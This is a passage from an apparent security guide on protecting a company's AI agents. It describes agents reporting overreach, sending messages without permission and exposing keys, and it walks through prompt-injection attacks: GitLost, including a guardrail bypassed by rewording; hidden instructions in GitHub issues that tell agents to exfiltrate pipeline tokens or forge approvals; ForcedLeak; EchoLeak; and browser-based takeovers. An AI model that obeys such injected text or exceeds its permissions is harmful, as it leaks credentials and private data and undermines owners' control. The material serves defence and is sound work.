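Open marketplaces list far more plugins and skills than any company could review. ClawHub nearly doubled in three months, to 65,175 listings in June. Its users do little of the checking. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of the listings had neither a star nor a comment. User reports are also slow, because somebody has to install a bad skill or read it closely before they can report it. OX Security used a harmless test server in April to show that other marketplaces have weak entry checks too.

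Central review can work better, but it has drawbacks. OpenAI required automated and human checks for ChatGPT plugins, an earlier format whose code ran on the provider's servers and could perform only the operations it had declared. OpenAI shut the plugins down in April 2024 after few people had adopted them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* attributes their failure to the programming skill they required and their limited functions, so it is weak evidence against review itself. Antiy adds that phone app stores have been fighting malicious uploads for years despite reviewing apps.

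Tarn's choice is easier than a marketplace's because its three agents need only a handful of skills. The support and operations agents can pay refunds and delete live services, so they should load skills only from a closed list of reviewed copies. Developers can try anything from an open marketplace on a machine that holds no company data or credentials, then ask for a review of what they want to keep.

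The main risk of a closed list is that people install skills that aren't on it, since installing a skill only requires copying a folder. Tarn should promise an answer to each request within a few days. It should also make the skill folders of the support and operations agents read-only, and search the developers' laptops for skills whose fingerprints are not on the list.

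## Securing agents that work in code repositories and build pipelines

Even if Tarn vets every skill and tool server, its coding agent still has to read what other people write, because software projects depend on their reports and suggestions. On a hosting site such as GitHub, anyone with an account can post an issue on a public project to report a fault or request a feature. They can also comment on issues and send pull requests, which propose code changes for the project's maintainers to merge or reject.

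A change to the same repository usually starts a build pipeline, a series of automatic jobs that test, package and publish the software. These jobs need credentials, such as a key to a cloud account or a token for publishing releases. Strangers can write text that the agent reads, and an agent running inside the pipeline may be able to reach credentials that control what every customer installs.

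Tarn's code is private, so its inventory lists only developers and whoever wrote the copied code as writers for the repository (row 5). Suppose the company publishes its instrument drivers in a public repository, under the same GitHub organisation as its private code, and lets the coding agent answer issues there. Anyone with a GitHub account can then write to the agent.

### GitLost, permission by permission

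In July 2026 the vendor Noma Security published an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs AI agents inside GitHub's pipelines. Levi, Noma's research lead, writes in *GitLost* that the vulnerable workflow started when someone assigned an issue, read the issue's title and body, could post a comment in reply, and could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. A team might have a good reason for each of these settings.

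| Step | Permission used | Did the attacker have it? |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker opens an issue in a public repository, posing as a sales executive with requests from a customer meeting | Any GitHub account | Yes |
| An automation assigns the issue, which starts the agent | The automation's right to assign issues | No |
| The agent fetches the README file from a public and a private repository | The agent's read access across the organisation | Only for the public one |
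| The agent posts both files in a public comment | The agent's right to comment | Not needed, since anyone can read the result |

The agent stayed within its permissions but acted as a confused deputy, using its own read access for someone who had none. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi varied the request until a version containing the word "Additionally" got through. When a safeguard depends on how a model interprets a request, an attacker can keep rephrasing the request to try to get past it.

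Levi's claim that an attacker only had to open an issue and wait is true only of organisations that had set up their workflow this way. By default, GitHub limits the agent to the current repository and public ones. According to GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a workflow can't read other private repositories unless someone supplies a personal access token, a key that carries its owner's access rights. Noma ran its published demonstration in its own repositories, so the demonstration shows that the attack works, but not how many companies were vulnerable to it.

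Reports of GitHub's response differ. Noma had proposed a warning in the documentation about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *GitLost* reported that GitHub had not added it and had not answered questions from the technology news site The Register. Forkast reported that GitHub updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration, but issued no CVE, advisory or public statement. GitHub probably made the change after The Next Web's article. In September, Cross (2026) wrote in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* that there were no reports of confirmed real-world exploitation.

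GitLost can reasonably be called a configuration mistake, since somebody has to add the token. It has no CVE, though, so Tarn can't rely on scanners and has to search its own workflow files for tokens that cover several repositories. Tarn can also search its agents' past comments for private text, because the attack leaves its result in public comments.

The basic method was more than a year old. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* described how, in 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner used an issue in a public repository to extract private information through GitHub's official tool server.

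GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on 28 October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). The agent has read-only access by default, and separate jobs do the writing. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), these protections don't cover workflows with direct write permissions or custom jobs. Read-only access wouldn't have stopped GitLost, because the agent only read files and posted a comment.

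A control from GitHub's research group fits the problem better. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a small program outside the model that attaches two sets of labels to the agent and to everything it reads or writes. Secrecy labels (S) mark what is confidential, and integrity labels (I) mark what trusted people have approved. The agent may write to a resource only if

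S(agent) ⊆ S(resource) and I(resource) ⊆ I(agent).

Suppose an agent that reads Tarn's private code carries that repository's secrecy label. If it tries to comment on a public issue, the first condition fails because the issue doesn't have the label, and the program blocks the comment. Under the second condition, an agent working from a stranger's text can't change anything that requires approved input. Rewording the issue makes no difference, because the program only compares labels. The program relies on those labels being correct, so Tarn would still have to test it.

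### How often attackers try

GitLost was a researcher's demonstration, but in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) looked for real attempts. Both work for Radware, a security vendor, and Nakibly also works at the Technion, an Israeli university. They searched for text that a maintainer wouldn't see when reading an issue on GitHub, for example, but that an agent would receive because it reads the raw text. Such text is usually hidden in an HTML comment, a passage between two markers that web pages don't display.

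The researchers collected all 95 million public issues and pull requests created from June to September 2026, and added about 47.6 million older items and comments from a public archive. After they removed routine markers left by software, 4.9 million items still contained hidden text. Two language models in turn narrowed these to 13,141 that seemed to address an AI agent. In 60% of those, all the hidden text came from the project's own templates, which GitHub copies into each new post. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and kept 2,281, from 435 repositories.

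| Purpose of the hidden text | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | An agent claims an issue so that other agents skip it |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | A request for code reviews in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | A line telling agents not to edit the section for humans |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | An instruction to copy the pipeline's token |

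The second model labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but the manual review found that only 32 of them were. The model had put the other 11 real attacks in a different category. A company that relies on a model alone to find hostile issues should expect many false alarms and some misses.

Nineteen of the 43 attacks tried to steal the agent's secrets. One, on Google's Gemini CLI project, looked like an ordinary bug report about API keys. Hidden text in the report addressed the project's duplicate-finding agent by name and told it to store an encoded copy of the pipeline's token under a name resembling the agent's normal output. Any later step that printed or posted the value would have leaked the token, and the encoding would have prevented GitHub from masking it in logs.

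Eight attacks tried to forge an agent's decision. In a Microsoft project, a fake note said that someone had already reviewed the issue, and it instructed the agent that screens new issues to let the issue through. The other 16 attacks tried to get an agent to do something else for the attacker. Eleven of these were copies of one bait issue, which told any agent working on it to promote the author's repositories.

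Another of the 16 closely resembled the connection between Tarn's support and coding agents (row 4). The owner of a small game bot lets users request features through the bot, which files each request as an issue. A coding agent then writes the feature. One user requested a new command that would also secretly award them a million points. The user told the agent to keep this part hidden during review and suggested disguising their name in the code. Tarn's private repository has the same weakness, because the support agent can turn a customer's ticket into a request for code.

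The researchers tested each of the 43 attacks on five models, giving them imitation tools that recorded commands without running them. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra never carried out an injected instruction. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, fully or partly carried out eight of the attacks (19%). Eleven of the 43 were copies of the bait issue, and Luna carried out none of them. If those copies count as one attack, Luna's rate is 8 in 33, or about 24%. No attack worked on any model after the researchers removed the HTML comments.

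Luna's result is worrying because companies tend to choose small, cheap models for agents that read every new issue. Seven of Luna's eight failures were in that role. The stronger models, Opus and Sonnet, returned no answer to 22 and 16 of the 43 items, respectively, so an attacker who can't control the agent may still be able to stop it from working. Opus also returned no answer to six items without the hidden text, and Sonnet to four, so the injection may not explain every refusal.

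Each model gave only one response per attack, and the standing instructions approximated those of the real projects. *GitInject* (2026) uses a more realistic setup. It creates temporary repositories and runs actual GitHub workflows, so credentials and permissions behave as they would in production. It documents eleven attacks in workflows built on four AI providers.

Nakibly and Babo estimate about one attack per 3.3 million items, which is good evidence that strangers are not yet attacking every repository. Attacks weren't rising from month to month either, with 15 in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September. The June figure includes the eleven bait issues.

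This figure doesn't measure Tarn's risk, because the 3.3 million posts include many in projects that run no agent, where an attack would be pointless. Attackers chose their targets. Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and nine named the agent's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had probably read the workflow first. Gemini CLI alone received four attacks. Tarn needs the rate among projects whose agents answer strangers, which the study doesn't include.

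The count is also a minimum, because it leaves out private repositories, most comments, and instructions in visible text. The study's detector would have missed the GitLost issue, whose request was in visible text. Attacks also stay online for a long time. On 10 November, 34 of the 43 were still there with their hidden text intact, including some in issues that maintainers had closed. If Tarn put a new agent to work on a backlog of old issues, the agent could read attacks that an earlier, better-protected agent had resisted.

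The potential damage also matters. An attacker can post an issue for free, and one who obtains a publishing key this way can reach everyone who installs the software. So Tarn should worry less about the number of attacks than about what a single successful attack would expose, because it can control that exposure.

### Configuration files that travel with a project

A repository also contains files that control how agents behave, including standing instructions, editor rules, lists of approved commands and the `.mcp.json` file, which can start an abandoned tool server. These files are copied along with the code, so a developer who copies a stranger's project may also be letting the stranger configure the agent.

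*Your AI, My Shell* (2025) tested this kind of attack on coding editors by planting instructions in outside material that developers use, such as rule files and project templates. It used 314 payloads against GitHub Copilot and Cursor, running models from 2025. The highest rate at which the attacks ran malicious commands was 84%.

Checking a repository's files for malicious commands isn't enough. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a demonstration in which 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, gave Claude Code a repository with no visible malware. While trying to set up the project, the agent met an error and ran an initialisation step from the project's documentation. That step fetched the attacker's command from elsewhere and ran it, opening a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider type commands on the machine.

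The attacker then had the developer's own access, which eWeek says included source code, browser sessions, GitHub tokens and cloud credentials. The harmful command was not in the repository before the agent ran the step, so code reviewers and scanners had little to find. The agent didn't have to break any rules, since following setup instructions is a normal part of its job.

Tarn's developers should therefore open unfamiliar projects only on the machine where they try out unreviewed skills, which has no company credentials. The limits on who may change MCP configuration files should also cover every other file that configures Tarn's agents. When a step downloads and runs something, reviewers should treat it as if it already contained the worst command its author could add later.

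### Secrets that agents write into files

An agent can also leak credentials without any attacker. When Claude Code asks to run a command, the developer can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then saves the exact command in `.claude/settings.local.json`, inside the project folder. If the command contains a password, anyone who uploads the folder to a public repository also publishes the password.

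In November 2026 Apiiro, an application security vendor, found public copies of the file in 103,617 repositories, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*. About 2% of them (1,994) exposed a total of 2,539 secrets, including an administrator's cloud key and the password to a medical-records database. Most of the repositories belonged to individual developers, but 63 organisations also appeared.

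Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that Claude Code automatically tells Git, the version-control program, to ignore the file, so people must have created and added these copies manually. According to Apiiro, the ignore rule sits in the developer's personal settings and doesn't travel with the project. It doesn't protect a copy on another machine or a file that someone has already committed. Apiiro also found that Claude had co-authored the commit in 539 of 1,105 repositories with exposed secrets. Cybernews doesn't explain why this total is smaller than 1,994. Co-authorship doesn't prove that the agent chose to include the file, but it makes a purely manual mistake a less convincing explanation for those cases.

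Ordinary secret scanners often miss these leaks because they look for recognisable formats, such as a provider's prefix followed by a long random string, and a database password typed into a command can look like any other word. Tarn should add the file to the ignore list inside each repository and search old commits for it. It should also have developers keep secrets in a secrets manager and refer to them by name in commands. Tarn has to replace any leaked credential as well as delete the file, because the repository's history and other people's copies will still contain the credential.

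Agents can publish other confidential material. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the screenshots came from more than 300 organisations and included billing records. A scanner that searches text for keys would not detect an invoice in a screenshot.

### The Amazon Q extension

An attacker can compromise a coding assistant through the build pipeline that publishes it. In July 2025 an attacker did this to plant an instruction in Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant for the Visual Studio Code editor. A GitHub token in the project's build configuration had wider permissions than it needed. The attacker used it to add a change to the extension's public repository, and the pipeline included the change in version 1.84.0, which went out to users.

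The added text told an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said a syntax error had kept the code from running, and it replaced the version with a clean one. The attacker's mistake protected customers, since the release had already passed all of Amazon's controls.

Amazon itself published the bad version, so checking the publisher would not have helped here, though it would have exposed the tampered Claude Code extension in October 2026. Users could have reduced the risk by waiting a few days before installing each update. Amazon could have prevented the attack by using a token with narrower permissions, or caught it by having a person compare the release with the changes developers meant to include.

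### Permissions for the pipeline

Tarn can apply these lessons by giving each job in the driver repository only the access it needs.

| Job | Who can start it | What it reads | Access | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort new issues | Anyone who opens an issue | The issue | This repository, read only; no secrets | Suggest one label from a fixed list |
| Write a change | A named maintainer | The approved issue and the code | This repository, its own branch only; no secrets | Open a pull request |
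| Test a change | Anyone who opens a pull request | The proposed code | This repository, read only; no secrets | Report whether the tests pass |
| Publish a release | A second person, after the merge | Merged code only | The publishing key | Publish the drivers |

Restricting who can start the agent is the easiest protection, but the restriction has to involve a person. In GitLost, an automation assigned the issue, though the assignment looked like a human decision. Before approving an issue, the maintainer should read the raw text, because the normal page doesn't show HTML comments. The agent should then receive the version the maintainer approved, because the author may be able to edit the issue afterwards.

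Each token should cover one repository. This would have stopped GitLost at its third step, whatever the model did. Limiting tokens this way used to be harder, but GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced in June that workflows can use the pipeline's built-in token. The organisation can also pay for the model through that token, so the job doesn't need a separate key for the model. If an agent needs to read several private repositories, Tarn should keep strangers' text away from it and run it where it can't reply in public.

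No job that reads outside text should hold secrets. This rule also applies in the private repository when the coding agent handles requests from the support agent, because a customer may have written the ticket behind the request. Tarn should also treat a proposed code change as outside text. The test job runs that code, so an attacker could use a pull request to steal any secret the job holds, even if no model is involved.

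Even an agent without secrets can give a wrong answer that another job may act on. The forged triage notes targeted this weakness. A wrong label on an issue does little harm if labels only sort the work, but it is dangerous if the pipeline treats a label as permission to deploy. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo also found 47 hidden markers that recorded an approval, readiness to merge or a skipped check. They saw no attacker copy one, and they didn't check whether the software reading the markers verifies who wrote them. Tarn should record approvals in a setting that only maintainers can change.

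Only a person should be able to merge changes the agent writes, even if an AI reviewer has approved them. Review takes time, and a busy team may approve changes without reading them. Keeping pull requests small helps, as does requiring a second reviewer for changes to the pipeline, the agent's configuration or the list of dependencies, since a few lines in those files can undo the other security settings.

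Removing hidden text is a useful addition to the limits on tokens and secrets. Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering by author, because removing every HTML comment would also break a project's own notices and agent instructions. Tarn can start by removing outsiders' HTML comments from what the agent reads and keeping those of its own staff. This filter would have removed the hidden text from the 30 attacks in Nakibly and Babo's study that outsiders posted, but not from the 13 posted from the repository owner's account. It also would not have stopped GitLost, so it can't replace those limits.

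## Limiting what agents can do on a computer and in a browser

An agent on a person's computer can usually do everything that person's account can do, unlike a pipeline job, which starts with permissions that somebody chose for it. Few people could list everything their account can do. For example, Tarn's operations agent might run on the IT manager's laptop, under the manager's own account, because the browser is there.

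### What an agent inherits from a user's account

Operating systems do a good job of separating one user from another, but much less to separate two programs that the same user runs. The operations agent therefore inherits:

- Files: every document the manager can open, including key files and other programs' settings.
- The command shell: the ability to install and start programs with the manager's rights.
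- Saved logins: browser sessions that let it act on a website without a password, and tokens that command-line programs have stored.
- The local network: test servers and internal sites that trust anyone in the office, and services running on the laptop itself.

OX Security's vendor report *One Step Away from a Massive Data Breach* examined OpenClaw, the open-source agent whose skill marketplace attackers filled with malware. It found that OpenClaw kept keys as plain text in the user's home folder, and that keys the user had deleted could survive in backup files.

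An agent can misuse this access without any attacker. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examines 342 Reddit posts and GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security. In a case reconstructed from one post, a user asks the agent to debug a project, and the agent searches the configuration files, reads one that contains a key and repeats the key in its answer. Another user complained that the agent had sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Of the 521 weaknesses identified, 35.3% concerned access control, the largest group. The researchers didn't confirm that an attacker could exploit each one, so the figure describes what people report.

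*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested a variant called QClaw with 205 attacks, and 113 succeeded. Only 3 of 11 attempts to break in from outside worked, compared with 12 of 14 attempts to collect credentials. The groups are small, but the pattern fits an agent with its user's rights, where breaking in is difficult but little stops an attacker afterwards.

### The one-click takeover of OpenClaw

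OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, receives messages from chat apps, passes them to the agent, and forwards the agent's commands to a process that runs them on the user's machine. The owner manages the gateway through a control panel in a web browser. Suwansathit and colleagues rated 7 of the gateway's 121 advisories critical and 47 high, more than for any other part of OpenClaw, because whoever controls the gateway can reach everything connected to it.

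The best-known flaw is CVE-2026-25253. *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), a report by the security vendor depthfirst, shows that an attacker could take control of a user's computer if the user just visited a hostile web page. The attack combined two kinds of misplaced trust.

The control panel immediately connected to whatever gateway was specified in the link that opened it, and sent that gateway the user's access token. A hostile page could automatically open a link that specified the attacker's gateway, which would then receive the token.

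The real OpenClaw gateway didn't check which site a connection request came from. Browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading data on another, but this rule doesn't cover WebSockets, which are connections that stay open so that both sides can send messages. The program receiving the request has to check where it comes from. Because the gateway didn't, the hostile page could use the stolen token to connect to it from inside the victim's browser, even if the attacker couldn't reach the machine directly from the internet.

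The token also allowed its holder to change OpenClaw's safety settings, so depthfirst could turn off the approval prompts and the sandbox and then run commands on the computer. An agent's credential should never grant permission to loosen the restrictions on that agent.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10 and lists version 2026.1.29 as the first safe one. That version asks the user to confirm a new gateway before connecting. Anyone who ran an older version should also replace the token, in case someone else has it.

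### Why "only reachable from this machine" is weak protection

Many developer tools have no login because they listen only on the loopback address (localhost), which other computers can't reach. OpenClaw's gateway also listened there by default, and according to *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026), it exempted local connections from strict authentication. But any program on the same machine can try to connect to that address, including a browser, which runs untrusted code from websites.

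An agent that browses makes this worse, because it may open pages its user would never visit. Microsoft (2026) demonstrated the problem on 18 June with an attack it named AutoJack. The target was AutoGen Studio, an open-source tool from Microsoft's own researchers for trying out groups of agents. When an agent on the same machine opened a hostile page to summarise it, the page could start any program under the developer's account. Three faults made this possible:

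1. The tool accepted connections only from pages with a local address. Microsoft says the agent's browser passed this check because it ran on the same machine.
2. The login check skipped the part of the tool that manages MCP servers, even when the developer had turned logins on.
3. That part ran whatever start-up command the request contained, without checking that it started a tool server.

Microsoft's explanation of the first fault is incomplete, because a browser normally reports the address of the page, not the address of the machine the browser runs on. But the check would be weak either way, because a script that the agent runs outside the browser can report any address.

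Microsoft reported no real attacks and said that the faulty code had never appeared in a release on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The Hacker News (2026) found it there in two pre-release builds, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2. An ordinary installation gives version 0.4.2.2, which doesn't contain the code. The developers had corrected the source code on GitHub, but when The Hacker News wrote, PyPI had no corrected build for people using the pre-releases. Tarn should check its inventory for those two pre-release versions.

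Microsoft recommends requiring a login for every sensitive local service and running the browsing agent under a different user account, in a container or on a virtual machine. A separate user account protects the developer's files and saved logins, but the agent can usually still reach the computer's loopback address. A container normally has its own loopback address, but some container software offers a route back to the host, so Tarn has to test for one.

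### Approval prompts

An approval prompt lets a person stop an action before it happens, if they can recognise that it is wrong. It suits rare actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a live service. But somebody has to be there to respond, so an agent that needs approval for every action can't work overnight.

In red-team work, approval prompts are often the weakest control. Microsoft advises developers to generate each prompt's text from the tool call rather than the agent's description of it, and to require stricter approval for actions that are harder to reverse. Tarn should use prompts in addition to the other boundaries, never as the only protection against a serious loss.

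To reduce the number of approval prompts, many products keep a list of commands the agent may run without asking. Suwansathit and colleagues count 77 advisories about the part of OpenClaw that enforces its list. Several of the flaws arose because OpenClaw checked a command's text, which the shell could interpret differently. The developers fixed these flaws one at a time, but a filter of this kind has to account for every way a shell might interpret a command.

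### The file-system and network sandbox

A sandbox avoids that problem because it limits what a command can reach, however the command is worded. The operating system blocks access to files outside the permitted folders and connections to addresses that aren't on an allowed list. If Tarn's coding agent follows a hidden instruction to read the developer's login keys, the read fails. If the agent finds a key inside the project, it can't send the key to an unlisted server.

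Sandboxes interrupt work. Installing a package fails until somebody permits access to the package registry, and a test may need a folder that nobody thought to allow. Developers respond by widening the permissions, which is the usual way a sandbox fails. A sandbox that allows access to the whole home folder protects very little. A permitted website can also receive stolen data if anyone can open an account there and collect what the agent uploads.

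Some sandboxes are themselves flawed. In their February data, Suwansathit and colleagues found eight advisories about access to files outside the permitted folder. OpenClaw had checked each path before resolving the symbolic links in it, so a link could lead outside the folder. A sandbox may also cover only the agent's shell commands, not the tool servers that start alongside the agent, so each server needs its own limits.

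### The container

A container gives the agent its own file system and list of running programs, and Tarn can delete the container after each task. The agent sees only the folders shared with it. It also loses access to the desktop, the user's applications and the user's logged-in browser, so it can't do some of the tasks people want an agent for.

Containers tend to fail through their settings. OpenClaw can run its tools in Docker, a common container program, but it originally didn't check the settings for shared folders and networking before passing them on. Someone who could influence those settings, for example through a malicious plugin, could give the container access to the connection that controls Docker. The agent could then start new containers with access to the whole computer. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six, which suggests that OpenClaw had been relying almost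 entirely on Docker's defaults. Containers account for 39 of the advisories, with 2 rated critical and 14 rated high.

A container also shares the core of the operating system with its host, so a flaw in that core can let a program escape the container. This matters most when the agent runs code that a stranger wrote.

### The separate machine

A virtual machine runs its own copy of the operating system, and a second physical computer shares only the network with the first. Either can contain an attack that takes over the agent's whole environment. For a single experiment, Microsoft suggests Windows Sandbox, a temporary Windows desktop that disappears when the user closes it.

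Separate machines cost money and take time to manage, and people have to copy work back and forth. Users may also be tempted to log in to everything again from the new machine, which restores much of the access that the move was meant to remove.

The other common failure is to put the agent on a rented server and leave the gateway that controls it open to the internet. OpenClaw's documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote use. Many gateways are still public, which Li and colleagues, in *ASTELD*, attribute to faulty Docker settings, cloud installations and deliberate choices.

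Counts of these gateways vary widely, and nearly all come from security vendors. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found 21,639 on 31 January 2026 by searching for the title of the control panel's web page. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported a higher count from SecurityScorecard. An article on longform.social gives 135,000 from SecurityScorecard in February and 63,070 from Censys on 31 March. Li and colleagues cite a figure of more than 500,000 for late March, about eight times Censys' count for the same period. Censys' figures are the easiest to interpret because it identifies the software by how it responds.

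A public control panel may still require a token. Li and colleagues' sources considered about 15,000 of the half million directly exploitable. According to Microsoft, more than 1,800 installations leaked API keys and other credentials in the first week. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026) gives the same number, but it is a machine-written summary of news coverage, not independent confirmation. Resecurity, another vendor, found hundreds of exposed installations. In several, an outsider could read private chats or run commands on the host.

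Closing the gateway's port removes a machine from most of these counts, but other services on it may still be open. According to the longform.social article, thousands of the hosts Censys confirmed also ran database services. The owner also needs to replace any key that was readable while the gateway was open.

### Agents that read screens and web pages

An agent with a browser may read a page's underlying text, a picture of the screen, or both. Either can contain things a person doesn't see. Microsoft's examples are text too small for people to read, page elements outside the visible area and instructions inside images. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is summarising a web page and finds hidden text telling it to reveal what else is in its context. An employee watching the screen would see an ordinary page, so supervision is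 a poor defence.

Models have become much harder to mislead in this way. With Anthropic's safeguards on, Claude Opus 5 withstood every attack in the company's 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample, this result would be consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, and a determined attacker would design new attacks to get around the safeguards.

These safeguards also address only text that misleads the model, while a page's code can act without the model's involvement. In AutoJack, the agent only had to open the page. Microsoft says its injection filter, Prompt Shields, might catch the instruction that sends an agent to a hostile page but doesn't stop the code that runs there. Even a model that resisted every injection would still need a browser that can't reach local services.

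Connections that control the browser remotely also need protecting. Suwansathit and colleagues' February data includes ten advisories about OpenClaw's browser tools, six of them high-severity. Some concerned control connections that required no login, so anyone who reached one could use every website where the agent was logged in.

The most useful restriction is therefore an empty browser profile, with no saved passwords or sessions. If a task needs a login, Tarn can create an account for the agent with only the rights the task requires. This takes more work than letting the agent use an employee's browser, and some websites don't offer limited accounts. On those websites, an employee should do the task.

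### Choosing boundaries for Tarn's agents

The operations agent is the hardest to confine because it both browses the web and holds the deployment role. Tarn should split it into two agents, so that the one that opens untrusted web pages has no credentials or data worth stealing.

| Agent | Where it runs | Files it can reach | Network it can reach | Logins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Container on a company server | A temporary folder | Mail, order and refund services | Its own service credentials |
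| Coding | Container, one for each task | A copy of one repository | Repository host and approved packages | A token for that repository |
| Operations, browsing | Virtual machine, deleted after each task | An empty download folder | Public websites only | None by default |
| Operations, deploying | A separate machine without a browser | Deployment settings | The cloud provider | The deployment role |

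Each agent also needs a connection to its model provider. Anything the browsing agent sends to the deploying agent is still untrusted, so it should arrive as information for a person to read and never start a deployment by itself.

An engineer should test each boundary from inside by trying to open a harmless marked file outside the permitted folders, connect to a test service on the host, and contact a server that isn't on the allowed list. All three attempts should fail. The engineer should repeat the test after every update, since a new version of the agent or the container software can change the defaults the boundary depends on.

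## Limiting what agents can do in databases and business applications

Tarn's support agent could leak every customer's record even if it ran in a well-built container, because the container has to let it reach the customer database. Only the permissions of its database account limit what it can read or change there.

Text that customers wrote, such as a delivery note, can mislead an agent connected to a database or business application. The agent can then expose or alter anything its account can reach. In *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), a demonstration by the security vendor Tenable, a prompt injection made an agent reveal credit card data and book a trip for $0.

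### ForcedLeak, from web form to outside server

Salesforce sells software in which companies keep their customer records, and Agentforce is its platform for building agents that work with them. In July 2025 Noma Security, the vendor that later published GitLost, found that an outsider could extract some of those records by filling in a form. Nytro (2025), in *ForcedLeak*, reposted Noma's account of the attack, which works like this:

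1. The attacker fills in a Web-to-Lead form, which companies put on their websites so that possible customers ("leads") can leave their details. The name, company and e-mail fields take 40 or 80 characters, but the description takes 42,000, which is ample room for instructions.
2. Salesforce stores the description with the rest of the lead. Nothing happens until somebody asks the agent about it.
3. An employee asks the agent to check the lead, answer the person's questions and draft an e-mail to them.
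4. The agent reads the description and treats the attacker's instructions as part of the request. It looks up the e-mail addresses of the company's leads and adds an image to its answer, with those addresses written into the image's web address.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image. The request goes to the attacker's server and delivers the data.

Salesforce let the browser load images only from a list of domains, which should have blocked the last step. But one domain on the list had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. The list also allowed every address under Amazon's cloud domain, where anyone can rent storage, so an attacker might not have needed the expired domain.

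Noma's test somewhat favoured the attacker. Noma wrote the employee's request, which told the agent to answer the questions in the record, so the hostile text looked like part of the task. The attack might have failed with a narrower request, although plenty of employees would phrase it the way Noma did.

Salesforce took back the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to web addresses outside a trusted list, The Hacker News (2025) reported. The company declined to say whether anyone had abused the flaw, according to an article from The Register that updategamers (2025) copied. The patches limited where the data could go but did not stop an agent working on one lead from reading the others.

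### Similar leaks in other products

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's mail and files, had a similar flaw called EchoLeak, which the company Aim Security demonstrated (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking e-mail, which Copilot retrieves when the employee later asks it a question. Instructions in the e-mail make Copilot put confidential data into the web address of an image. Microsoft blocked images from unknown domains, so Aim routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service that the rules allowed.

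Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim published it, and said it had no evidence of real attacks. Making an agent read-only doesn't prevent a leak if its answers can load images. EchoLeak worked even though Copilot couldn't send e-mail by itself. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Tarn shouldn't read much into small differences between such scores.

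Supabase hosts databases and offers a tool server for querying them. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) summarises a scenario from the company General Analysis in which a developer asks the Cursor editor's agent to list the latest support tickets. The agent uses an account that bypasses row-level security, the database rules that decide which rows each user may see. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) explains that one ticket tells the agent to fetch private data and write it into a text field that the attacker can read.

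General Analysis built this scenario as a demonstration, so it had no victims. Supabase said it was working on finer permissions for access tokens, clearer warnings and a detector for prompt injections. But much of the problem came from the choice of account, and a patch to the tool server can't fix that if a customer keeps using the powerful account.

CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) covers two more attacks that start with a form, both published by the vendor Capsule Security in April 2026. PipeLeak used a Salesforce lead form again, and ShareLeak used a SharePoint form connected to an agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The agents sent the data out by e-mail, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026), so a list of trusted web addresses would not have stopped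 the attacks.

Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reports that Microsoft patched ShareLeak in January 2026. Claw Times also claims that the patch did not fully stop the leak, but Security Boulevard's account contains nothing to support this. Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and made human confirmation the default when its agents send e-mail.

Microsoft 365 Copilot had another leak in June. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) reported that the vendor Varonis could extract e-mails, login codes and private files if the victim clicked one link. The data again left through a permitted Microsoft address.

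Lists of permitted addresses are still worth having if somebody maintains them. PromptArmor, another vendor, advises Salesforce customers to avoid entries that cover any site where outsiders can post content, and to block images from sites that don't need to supply them. But the attacks together used images, e-mail and a database field to get data out, and a company can easily overlook one route, so Tarn should also reduce what the agent can read.

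### Hostile text in stored documents and memory

The text used in ForcedLeak could have been in the database for months before an employee asked about the lead containing it. Patching the product doesn't remove such text, so Noma advised Salesforce's customers to search their existing leads for suspicious instructions.

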